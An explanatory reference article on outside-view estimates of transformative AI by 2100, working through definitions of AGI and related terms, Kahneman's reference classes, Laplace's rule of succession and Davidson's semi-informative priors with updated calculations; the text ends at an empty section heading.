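# Base rates and general arguments for transformative AI this century

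## What is being estimated, and what a base rate can say about it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on details of AI itself, such as how capable current systems are, how much computing power the next ones will have, and which technical problems remain. Without those details, people can still estimate a rough probability that it will arrive by 2100 from general facts, such as how many years researchers have already spent trying to build it or how the growth of the world economy has changed over ten thousand years.

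The result depends heavily on what event forecasters count as transformative AI and which past cases they compare it with.

### Transformative AI and the terms around it

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the standard definition of transformative AI: AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding where philanthropic money should go, and asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in a given field could match them. The definition concerns only the AI's effects, so it leaves open whether the system is conscious or has most human abilities.

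"On the scale of the industrial revolution" leaves a lot of room for judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. A system meets it by fitting any one of these descriptions:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
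- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky expected that anything on this list would probably satisfy the short definition too, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by what a machine can do. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a study for Open Philanthropy, defines it as one or more computer programs that match any human at virtually every cognitive task and cost no more than paying a person to do the same work. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*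 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI for the spring 2026 round as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did all this at three times the human cost would count as AGI under the panel's definition but not under Davidson's.

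Executives often use the term "AGI" without specifying a threshold. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, so their statements do not settle whether any of the definitions above has been met.

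Two further terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once engineers could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both terms, respondents were asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two should arrive close together, but the date by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance was about 70 years later than their date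 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have started forecasting adoption.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question expressly ruled out a deployment requirement. They also attach to the survey's HLMI result an older definition that is much easier to meet, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Readers should therefore check which definition of HLMI a forecast uses.

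Explosive growth is a purely economic threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the term for growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in under three years at 30%. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by growth, as AI that drives gross world product to grow at 20–30% a year. Recovery from a disaster could also meet a threshold based only on the growth rate. If world output fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 80 the next year, it would have grown by 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, rule this out by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

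An example adapted from Karnofsky's 2016 post shows that AI can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Suppose that in the 2040s AI systems read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technological progress speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Suppose also that these systems are poor at teaching children, negotiating contracts and wiring houses. They would be transformative AI under the short definition, but not AGI, HLMI or FAOL, because there would be many cognitive tasks they could not do. They need not produce explosive growth either, since growth in the Industrial Revolution came nowhere near 30% a year. In the historical data that Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.3% around 1400 and 3% only shortly after 1900.

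HLMI and FAOL could also arrive without a transition. This would happen if a laboratory built machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people, and governments then banned their use. Sarma and colleagues deal with such cases by separating three stages: the existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the onset of measurable effects on society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

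Several of the general arguments give a probability of AGI, and others give a probability of explosive growth. Karnofsky thought that most AGI-like systems would very likely be transformative, and that transformative AI was possible without them. If so, the probability of AGI is a rough lower bound on the probability of transformative AI, provided people use the capability.

### Base rates, reference classes and priors

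A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of both while helping to write a textbook.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked all the members to write down how long the rest would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that around 40% had never finished, and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below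 average. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

The team members based their own estimates on their plan, their progress and the chapters they had written, an approach that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the inside view. Fox answered from the outside view, which means forecasting from comparable cases and leaving out the details of the case at hand. His reference class was teams that had tried to develop a curriculum from scratch, and their base rate of completion was about 60%.

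That 60% can also serve as a prior, the probability a person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Fox's remark that the team was a little below average is evidence that lowers the probability of finishing to somewhat below 60%. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the particulars. He considers it a fluke that the outside view came so close, and cautions that the method gives a roughly correct estimate only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

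On the inside view, one asks questions such as how much computation AGI would need and when that amount will become affordable. For the outside view, Davidson notes that a well-funded scientific field is explicitly trying to build AGI, and that such fields have achieved many ambitious goals over the last few centuries, but also that developments with so large an impact are very rare. Davidson treats the resulting probability as a starting point, to be adjusted up or down based on what is known about AI.

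Choosing the reference class is much harder here than it was for the textbook. Fox could think of quite a few teams doing nearly the same thing as his own, but no past project closely resembles building AGI. Grouping it with the ambitious goals of well-funded sciences gives a fairly high base rate, while grouping it with transformations as large as the Industrial Revolution gives a much lower one, because there have been so few. Both groupings are reasonable, and the method doesn't determine which to prefer. Davidson therefore uses several classes and calls the weights on them highly subjective. He also acknowledges that he stretches Kahneman's term "outside view" by including loose analogies as well as close ones.

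### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Base rates often come as a chance per year, but the question is about the rest of the century, so answering it means converting one to the other. The same conversion applies to floods. A "1-in-100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100-Year Flood* gives the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage as 26%. The chance of a year without such a flood is 0.99, so the chance of thirty flood-free years in a row is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, which leaves a 0.26 chance of at least one flood.

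In general, if the chance each year is *p* and there are *n* years, the chance that the event happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

There are 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. At 1% a year, the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time is 1 − 0.99^74, or about 52%. Adding up the yearly chances would give 74%, which is too high because each year's 1% applies only if transformative AI has not already arrived.

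| Chance each year | Chance by 2050 (24 years) | Chance by 2100 (74 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 21% | 52% |
| 3% | 52% | 90% |

Yearly chances that all sound small can imply very different chances of transformative AI by 2100. Few people have a firm intuition about whether the chance of a technological upheaval next year is 0.1% or 1%, but the first makes transformative AI by 2100 unlikely and the second makes it about as likely as not. Conversely, a 10% chance by 2100 corresponds to roughly 0.14% a year, a 20% chance to 0.3%, and a two-in-three chance to 1.5%.

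The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If it changes, one multiplies the chances of failure for each year, and the total chance of success by 2100 is often similar. With 0.5% a year for the first 37 years and 1.5% for the next 37, the chance by 2100 is about 52%, the same as with a constant 1%. The probability shifts later, however, and the chance for the first half of the period falls from 31% to 17%.

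Uncertainty about the rate matters more. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3% a year. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 7% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so the forecaster's overall probability should be the average, about 48%. Putting the average rate of 1.55% into the formula instead would give 69%, which is too high. The forecaster should also update as years pass. Ten years without transformative AI would be less surprising at the lower rate, so the probability of the higher rate would drop from 50% to about 43%.

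### The burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky gathered a set of these general arguments to answer how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before anyone should take it seriously. Many people's first reaction to the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century is that it is too wild to accept without an extremely strong case. Karnofsky had shared that reaction and wanted to know what could justify it.

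Karnofsky answered that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very improbable. When a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the huge number of startups and how few ended up anything like Google, which gives a low prior. The burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome that prior, and the founder can try to supply it by showing what sets this company apart. Karnofsky went through several such starting points for transformative AI to see how low a prior each one gives. He mainly meant AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

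Karnofsky concluded that transformative AI, "or something equally momentous", is somewhat likely this century even before considering the details of AI research. He wrote the essay to show that forecasts based on those details don't have to overcome an enormous prior against them. His own probabilities drew on such forecasts and were higher than the general arguments alone would give. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive, had produced most of the reports the essay relies on.

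The words "or something equally momentous" broaden what is being estimated. Some of the general arguments, particularly those from economic history, are about upheavals of a certain size and give little information about their cause. In 2016, Karnofsky listed other candidates, including far better control of human biology, extremely cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and global catastrophes such as pandemics. He thought that most of these were not much more likely than transformative AI over the following twenty years, and that rapid progress in AI could make several of them happen sooner. A probability for "something momentous" still covers the whole list, so only part of it can be assigned to AI.

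The general arguments include some that the essay does not develop. Researchers have been trying to build AI for only about seventy years, and their resources have grown fast, so the coming decades may contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Technologies have transformed the world before, and we can count how often this happened and measure how long they took to spread. Economic growth has accelerated over ten thousand years, and extending that pattern leads to explosive growth this century. But growth in the richest countries has been steady for generations, which raises the question of what automating labour would change. Sceptics object that there are a great many centuries, so any given one is unlikely to be the most important, while others argue that this century is already unusual in some ways. Firms that automate work would save the wages they now pay for it, so they have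 a reason to keep funding AI development. AI researchers and experienced forecasters have also given their own dates and probabilities. People have been predicting advanced AI since the 1950s, and the accuracy of those predictions affects how much we should trust new ones.

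## A probability from the years of effort so far

AI research is usually dated from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College considered how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Building AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a short annual update on how much labour and computing power has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date, based only on this information.

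### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a problem of the same form. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if someone knows only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, which is far too confident if *N* is only three.

Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed chance *p* of rising each day, and treated every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. For a given *p*, the chance of *N* sunrises in a row is *p*^*N*. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*N* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *N* + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(*N* + 2). Dividing 1/(*N* + 2) by 1/(*N* + 1) gives the chance of a sunrise tomorrow after *N* sunrises so far:

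(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

This is the rule of succession. After three sunrises, it gives a probability of 4/5 for a fourth. An observer would get the same answers by imagining two days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without, and then calculating the fraction of all the days that had a sunrise.

To apply the rule to AI, we count years without AGI instead of sunrises. There were 64 such years from 1956 to the end of 2020, so the chance of another was 65/66, and the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of no AGI through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. So as of the end of 2020, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson chose that year because Karnofsky had said in 2016 that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

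Laplace's rule is too optimistic about the early years. Before any failures, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, though people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The excess optimism carries over to 2020. Under the rule, the 64 years of failure are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but even before research began there was good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when we already know that most buildings last much longer.

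The early predictions also depend on how long each attempt lasts, because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance whatever its length. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, and if each attempt lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's idea of a fixed but unknown chance of success and makes the starting belief adjustable. The calculation needs four inputs:

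- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the first unit of effort succeeds, judged before anyone has seen a failure.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting belief. A larger *v* means that failures change it less.
- The start date is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The definition of a trial says what one unit of effort is, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power.

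The imaginary observations explain the formula. A forecaster starts as if there had already been *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials, a success rate of *f*. After *n* real failures there are still *v* successes, but now in *v*/*f* + *n* trials, so the chance of success on the next trial is

*v*/(*v*/*f* + *n*).

Setting *v* = 1 and *f* = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. The starting belief about *p* is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes Laplace's flat one.

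With *v* = 1, the chances of failure in successive years cancel just as they did for Laplace. The chance of no success in *m* further trials is

(1/*f* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300 when a trial is a calendar year. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020 and there are 16 more trials to the end of 2036, so the chance of no AGI by then is (299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16) = 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave.

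| First-trial probability | Years until a 50% chance, seen from 1956 | Chance in the first 100 years | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance by 2036, seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 99% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 50% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 25% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 9% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, based mainly on how long other scientific fields took to reach ambitious goals and how rarely technologies have transformed work, but calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The best-guess first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.3%, and the resulting chance by 2036 is 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial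 probability.

The table also shows that decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence for the common claim that it must be far off. They mostly lower the estimates of people who were very optimistic at the start. Sixty-four years without success reduce a yearly chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064, because someone who expected the work to take centuries is not surprised that it took more than 64 years. According to Davidson, a probability much below 5% by 2036 has to rest mainly on an expectation, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

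The number of virtual successes, *v*, has a smaller effect. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. The yearly chance drops to 1/200 with *v* = 1, to 1/1100 with *v* = 0.1, and only to 1/110 with *v* = 10. If the true chance were 1% a year, a hundred failures in a row would happen 37% of the time, so they should change a forecaster's estimate somewhat but not drastically. Davidson therefore prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

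The start date matters less if years with more technological progress count for more. People have been trying to automate their work for thousands of years, and if every year since 5000 BC counts equally as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 0.2%. However, a year in the Bronze Age saw much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, measured by growth in French income per person, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to just 139 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%. Starting in 2000 instead, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%.

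### The calculation at the end of 2026

Six more years have passed, and 74 years of the century remain. The table below is this reference's own calculation, using the same formula with *v* = 1, *n* = 70 and calendar years as trials.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 6% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 12% | 30% |

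For the central row, the chance of no AGI by 2100 is (299 + 70)/(299 + 70 + 74) = 369/443, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of AGI. Laplace's rule would give 51%. With half a virtual success instead of one, the central figure falls from 17% to about 14%, and the highest from 30% to about 21%.

The calculation counts 2021 to 2026 as years without AGI. If the executives who say AGI has already arrived are right by Davidson's definition, the table no longer applies.

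The probability by 2100 in the central row would have been 18% if calculated at the end of 2020. It is now 17%, almost entirely because six fewer years remain in the century. The six extra failures account for only about a fifth of a percentage point of the drop.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because a year with thousands of AI researchers surely offers more chances of success than a year with a few dozen. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. It might take ten times as much as people have done so far, or ten thousand times. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period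 of about twenty years, which is strangely precise given how little is known about the work required.

To set the first-trial probability for the new trials, Davidson assumes that the calendar-year version implicitly applied to a typical research field, whose workforce grows by 4.3% a year, as the effective number of researchers in the United States did from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate gets the same probabilities as before. AI has grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers, Davidson's preferred measure, rose by about 11% a year over the two decades before the report.

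At 11% growth, 1% increases come about two and a half times as often as at 4.3%, so each year of AI research counts as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 further trials. With the central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the calendar-year result. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but the 299 in the denominator stays the same, so the probability rises. The size of the rise depends on what counts as typical growth, and with 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, theAGI probability is about 5%.

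A further version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. The largest training run as of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took around 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson converts computation into an equivalent amount of research using an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in the same period, so one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion.

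Davidson also makes some estimates from biology, which he calls highly speculative and a departure from the spirit of the exercise. One assumes that AGI is impossible with less than 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. These amounts are 20 tenfold steps apart, and GPT-3 was about 2.5 steps along. A further 3.3 steps by 2036 would give a probability of 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. Decades of failed research barely lower this estimate, because it assumes that nobody had enough computing power to succeed. Averaging the different ways of counting computation gives about 15% by 2036, nearly four times the calendar-year figure.

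### Weighting the versions

Forecasters who find several of these versions plausible can average them, just as they can average two possible yearly rates. Davidson likewise reduces the weight on versions that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020.

If two calendar-year versions have equal weight in 1956, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the other with 1/1000, the chance of 64 failures is 61% under the first and 94% under the second. By 2020 their weights should be in that same ratio, which makes them 39% and 61%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal.

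The same method can include the possibility that AGI is impossible. Each year of failure makes impossibility a little more likely, by an amount that depends on how likely success would be if AGI were possible. Someone who started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/100, should have reached 29% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they should have reached 67%. Davidson considers 67% implausibly high and takes it as a reason to avoid such large first-trial probabilities.

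The final estimates combine all of these choices:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
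| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts most of its weight on a late start date, which leaves out much of the evidence from earlier years of failed effort. Davidson set the weights by intuition and regards the low and high estimates as fairly extreme, because each combines several inputs that push the probability in the same direction.

The central estimate rises quickly at first and then slowly. Epoch AI puts it at 11% by 2050, only three points above the figure for 2036. The rise slows because Davidson assumes slower growth after 2036, with the number of researchers rising 4.3% a year, spending on the largest training run staying flat, and the cost of computation halving every two and a half years. Much of the probability for the second half of the century therefore depends on forecasts of how much people will invest in AI decades from now.

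Those forecasts are easy to miss in a headline figure of 20%. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before publication, and his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, which makes every assumption clear in the introduction, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Readers of the second kind of paper have to search for its assumptions. That is worth doing here, because the rate at which computation substitutes for research comes from one study of image recognition. If one doubling of computation were worth as much as one doubling of research, the chance by 2036 with $100 million of spending would rise from 7% to 13%.

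### What growth since 2021 does to the estimates

Davidson calculated in advance that if there were still no AGI by the end of 2025, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. These figures imply that the model gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025. Ruling out an arrival in those years lowers the 20% for the whole century to about 17%, the same as the central calendar-year figure.

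This assumes that researchers and computing power grew as forecast, and in a field moving this fast they may well have grown faster. Faster growth can raise the total probability only if it is still to come. Growth that has already happened without producing AGI counts as additional failed trials, which lower the chance of success on each new one.

The computation version shows how this works. The following figures are again this reference's own, and assume a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, a 1956 start and Davidson's exchange rate of five doublings to one. In the central forecast, the largest training run grows by about twelve factors of ten between 2020 and 2100. If it had grown steadily towards that forecast, the chance of AGI by 2100 would now be 18%.

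Suppose instead that the largest run had already grown a thousandfold by the end of 2026. If growth from 2027 matches the forecast, the chance is still about 18%. If the extra growth just came early, and the run in 2100 is no larger than before, the chance drops to 16%. If investors respond to recent progress by paying for two more factors of ten than expected, it rises to 21%.

The researcher version behaves similarly. It gives 19% by 2100 if the number of researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% a year afterwards. If the number had grown by 20% a year since 2020 and kept doing so until 2036, it would give 22%. These changes are all small compared with the effect of raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100.

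Both versions count only human researchers. Davidson notes that the number of AI researchers can't grow 11% a year indefinitely, because they would soon make up most of the world's population, but makes an exception if AI systems add to the effective number. AI that does research would raise the number of trials each year well above the number calculated from human researchers alone.

### Research is not a series of independent tries

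Each research attempt builds on earlier ones, so the chance of success can change over time, unlike the chance of rolling a six. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the necessary hardware and ideas didn't exist. The chance of success probably stayed near zero for decades and then rose as the hardware and ideas developed. A formula that gives the first year the highest chance of success therefore has the trend backwards.

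Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference. With *v* = 1, the formula gives a curve showing the probability, as seen from 1956, that AGI arrives in each later year. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the curve starts at 1/300 and falls slowly, reaching a quarter of that height after about 300 years. A forecaster can accept this curve as a description of how much effort AGI might need without believing that research resembles rolling dice. A flat curve with the same first-year probability gives 5.3% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. Davidson expects other reasonable curves to change the probability for the period after 2020 by no more than a factor of two, but says the argument for this is not conclusive.

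A more realistic model requires several separate achievements before AGI is possible. Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. Requiring two achievements then raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. This is because AGI was very unlikely to arrive in the early years, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones.

Davidson's reply only works if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Laplace's original calculation gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one achievement is missing. Someone who knew that three independent achievements were missing, each with the same 20% chance, would put the probability of AGI by then at 0.8%. The reply therefore holds for an isolated person who gets only annual updates, but it is much weaker for anyone who can look at current AI systems and judge what they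 lack.

One academic reviewer thought these changes over time deserved more attention. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, the inputs need recalculating after each one. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI, and either would change the chance of success in ways that past years of effort don't reveal.

### Where the first number comes from

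A reader commented on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of the explanation posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial", and that it would not have a sensible probability even if there were one, and concludes that the method is "useless".

The complaint about the first trial can be answered, because a forecaster can set its probability without thinking about 1956 at all. The number is a compact way of stating how long AGI seemed likely to take. With one virtual success, choosing 1/300 is the same as believing that a serious scientific field had a 25% chance of building AGI within a century. The length of a trial doesn't matter either, if we choose the probability to match. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the first-trial probability becomes 1/3589, there are 768 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance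 of AGI by 2036 is still 4.2%.

It is harder to show that any particular value is sensible. The record of AI research only weakly favours a first-trial probability of 1/1000 over 1/100, because 70 years without AGI had a 93% chance of happening under the lower value and a 59% chance under the higher one. But the probability of AGI by 2100 is 6% with the lower value and 30% with the higher one. The formula turns a judgement about how hard AGI is into a consistent forecast, but that judgement needs a separate basis. Davidson suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether it would have given reasonable probabilities.

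Another worry is that the same method could give a substantial probability to almost anything, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is trying to turn lead into gold by alchemy, people have been failing at it for much longer, and there is far more reason to think it impossible. For AGI, the human brain at least shows that general intelligence can exist. This reply is fair, but it again makes the estimate depend on choosing the inputs well.

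The same academic reviewer thought Davidson's estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but doubted that a single estimate was the right thing to want. Someone who is confident that the chance of AGI by 2100 is 18% reports the same probability as someone who can't decide between 6%, 17% and 30% and averages them, even though the second person knows much less. The reviewer preferred to keep several probabilities, each with its own weight, and to choose actions that avoid serious regret if a less favoured one turns out to be right. There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of yet, which a range of 5% to 35% doesn't obviously cover.

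### Falling estimates while AI improves

Every year without AGI lowers the formula's estimate for the following year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 at the end of 2026. Most people who watched AI systems improve over those six years would have raised their own estimates.

The decline is tiny. It matters more that the formula would have given the same answer if AI had made no progress since 2020. Its only evidence is whether AGI exists, so a year in which systems learn to do many new kinds of work counts the same as a year in which nothing happens. Even the versions based on researchers and computation measure what people put into AI but not the results. Davidson points out that rapid growth in the number of researchers is itself a sign that earlier research went well, and that none of the versions takes this into account.

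The omission is deliberate, since the aim was to find a starting point before looking at AI itself. In 2021 Davidson thought that looking at AI's capabilities would lower the near-term probability, because the best systems were still far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Evidence that AI has since come closer to doing such work is a reason to raise the starting estimate of 17% by 2100, but the formula doesn't determine by how much.

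## How often world-changing technologies arrive, and how fast they spread

The 17% chance of AGI by 2100 depends on a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year. Davidson based that number on four reference classes, each of which suggests a first-trial probability or a limit on it. The last column of the table applies Davidson's formula to the 70 years without AGI so far and the 74 years left in the century.

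| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3000 (lower bound) | 2% |
| | 1/300 (conservative estimate) | 17% |
| | 1/50 (optimistic estimate) | 38% |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 30% |
| Developments that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 27% |
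| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 24% |

Davidson thinks a reasonable person's estimates could differ from these numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Much of the uncertainty comes from how people compiled the lists of past cases.

### Ambitious technologies and the projects that failed

Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most relevant class because a serious field is trying to build AGI. Davidson's evidence is a list of eleven successes, in areas such as medicine, transport and energy, that took a median of 75 years.

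If those eleven were typical of all ambitious projects, a new one would have about a 50% chance of success within 75 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. But the list includes no failures. If for every success there were another equally ambitious field that will never reach its goal, only a quarter of projects would succeed within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would drop to 1/226. With three failures for every success, it would drop to 1/526.

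Davidson acknowledges this selection bias and tries to correct for it in the conservative estimate of 1/300. By the same arithmetic, 1/300 amounts to assuming three failures for every two successes. That seems a fair guess, though Davidson has no count of the failures.

A list of technologies looks very different if it starts from ambitions rather than achievements. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested using "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", and named immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last. But most of the others never had a serious research field behind them, so they are weaker comparisons for AGI than Davidson's eleven.

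Davidson also checks that the method doesn't predict too many transformative technologies. Suppose scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten of them. If each had a 1/50 chance of success per year, we would expect about two successes a decade, far more than history suggests. Davidson expects less than half a success in ten years, which implies an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. Expecting less than a quarter of a success lowers the limit to 1/300. Davidson gives little weight to the exact figures because they depend on which projects count as transformative.

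### General-purpose technologies

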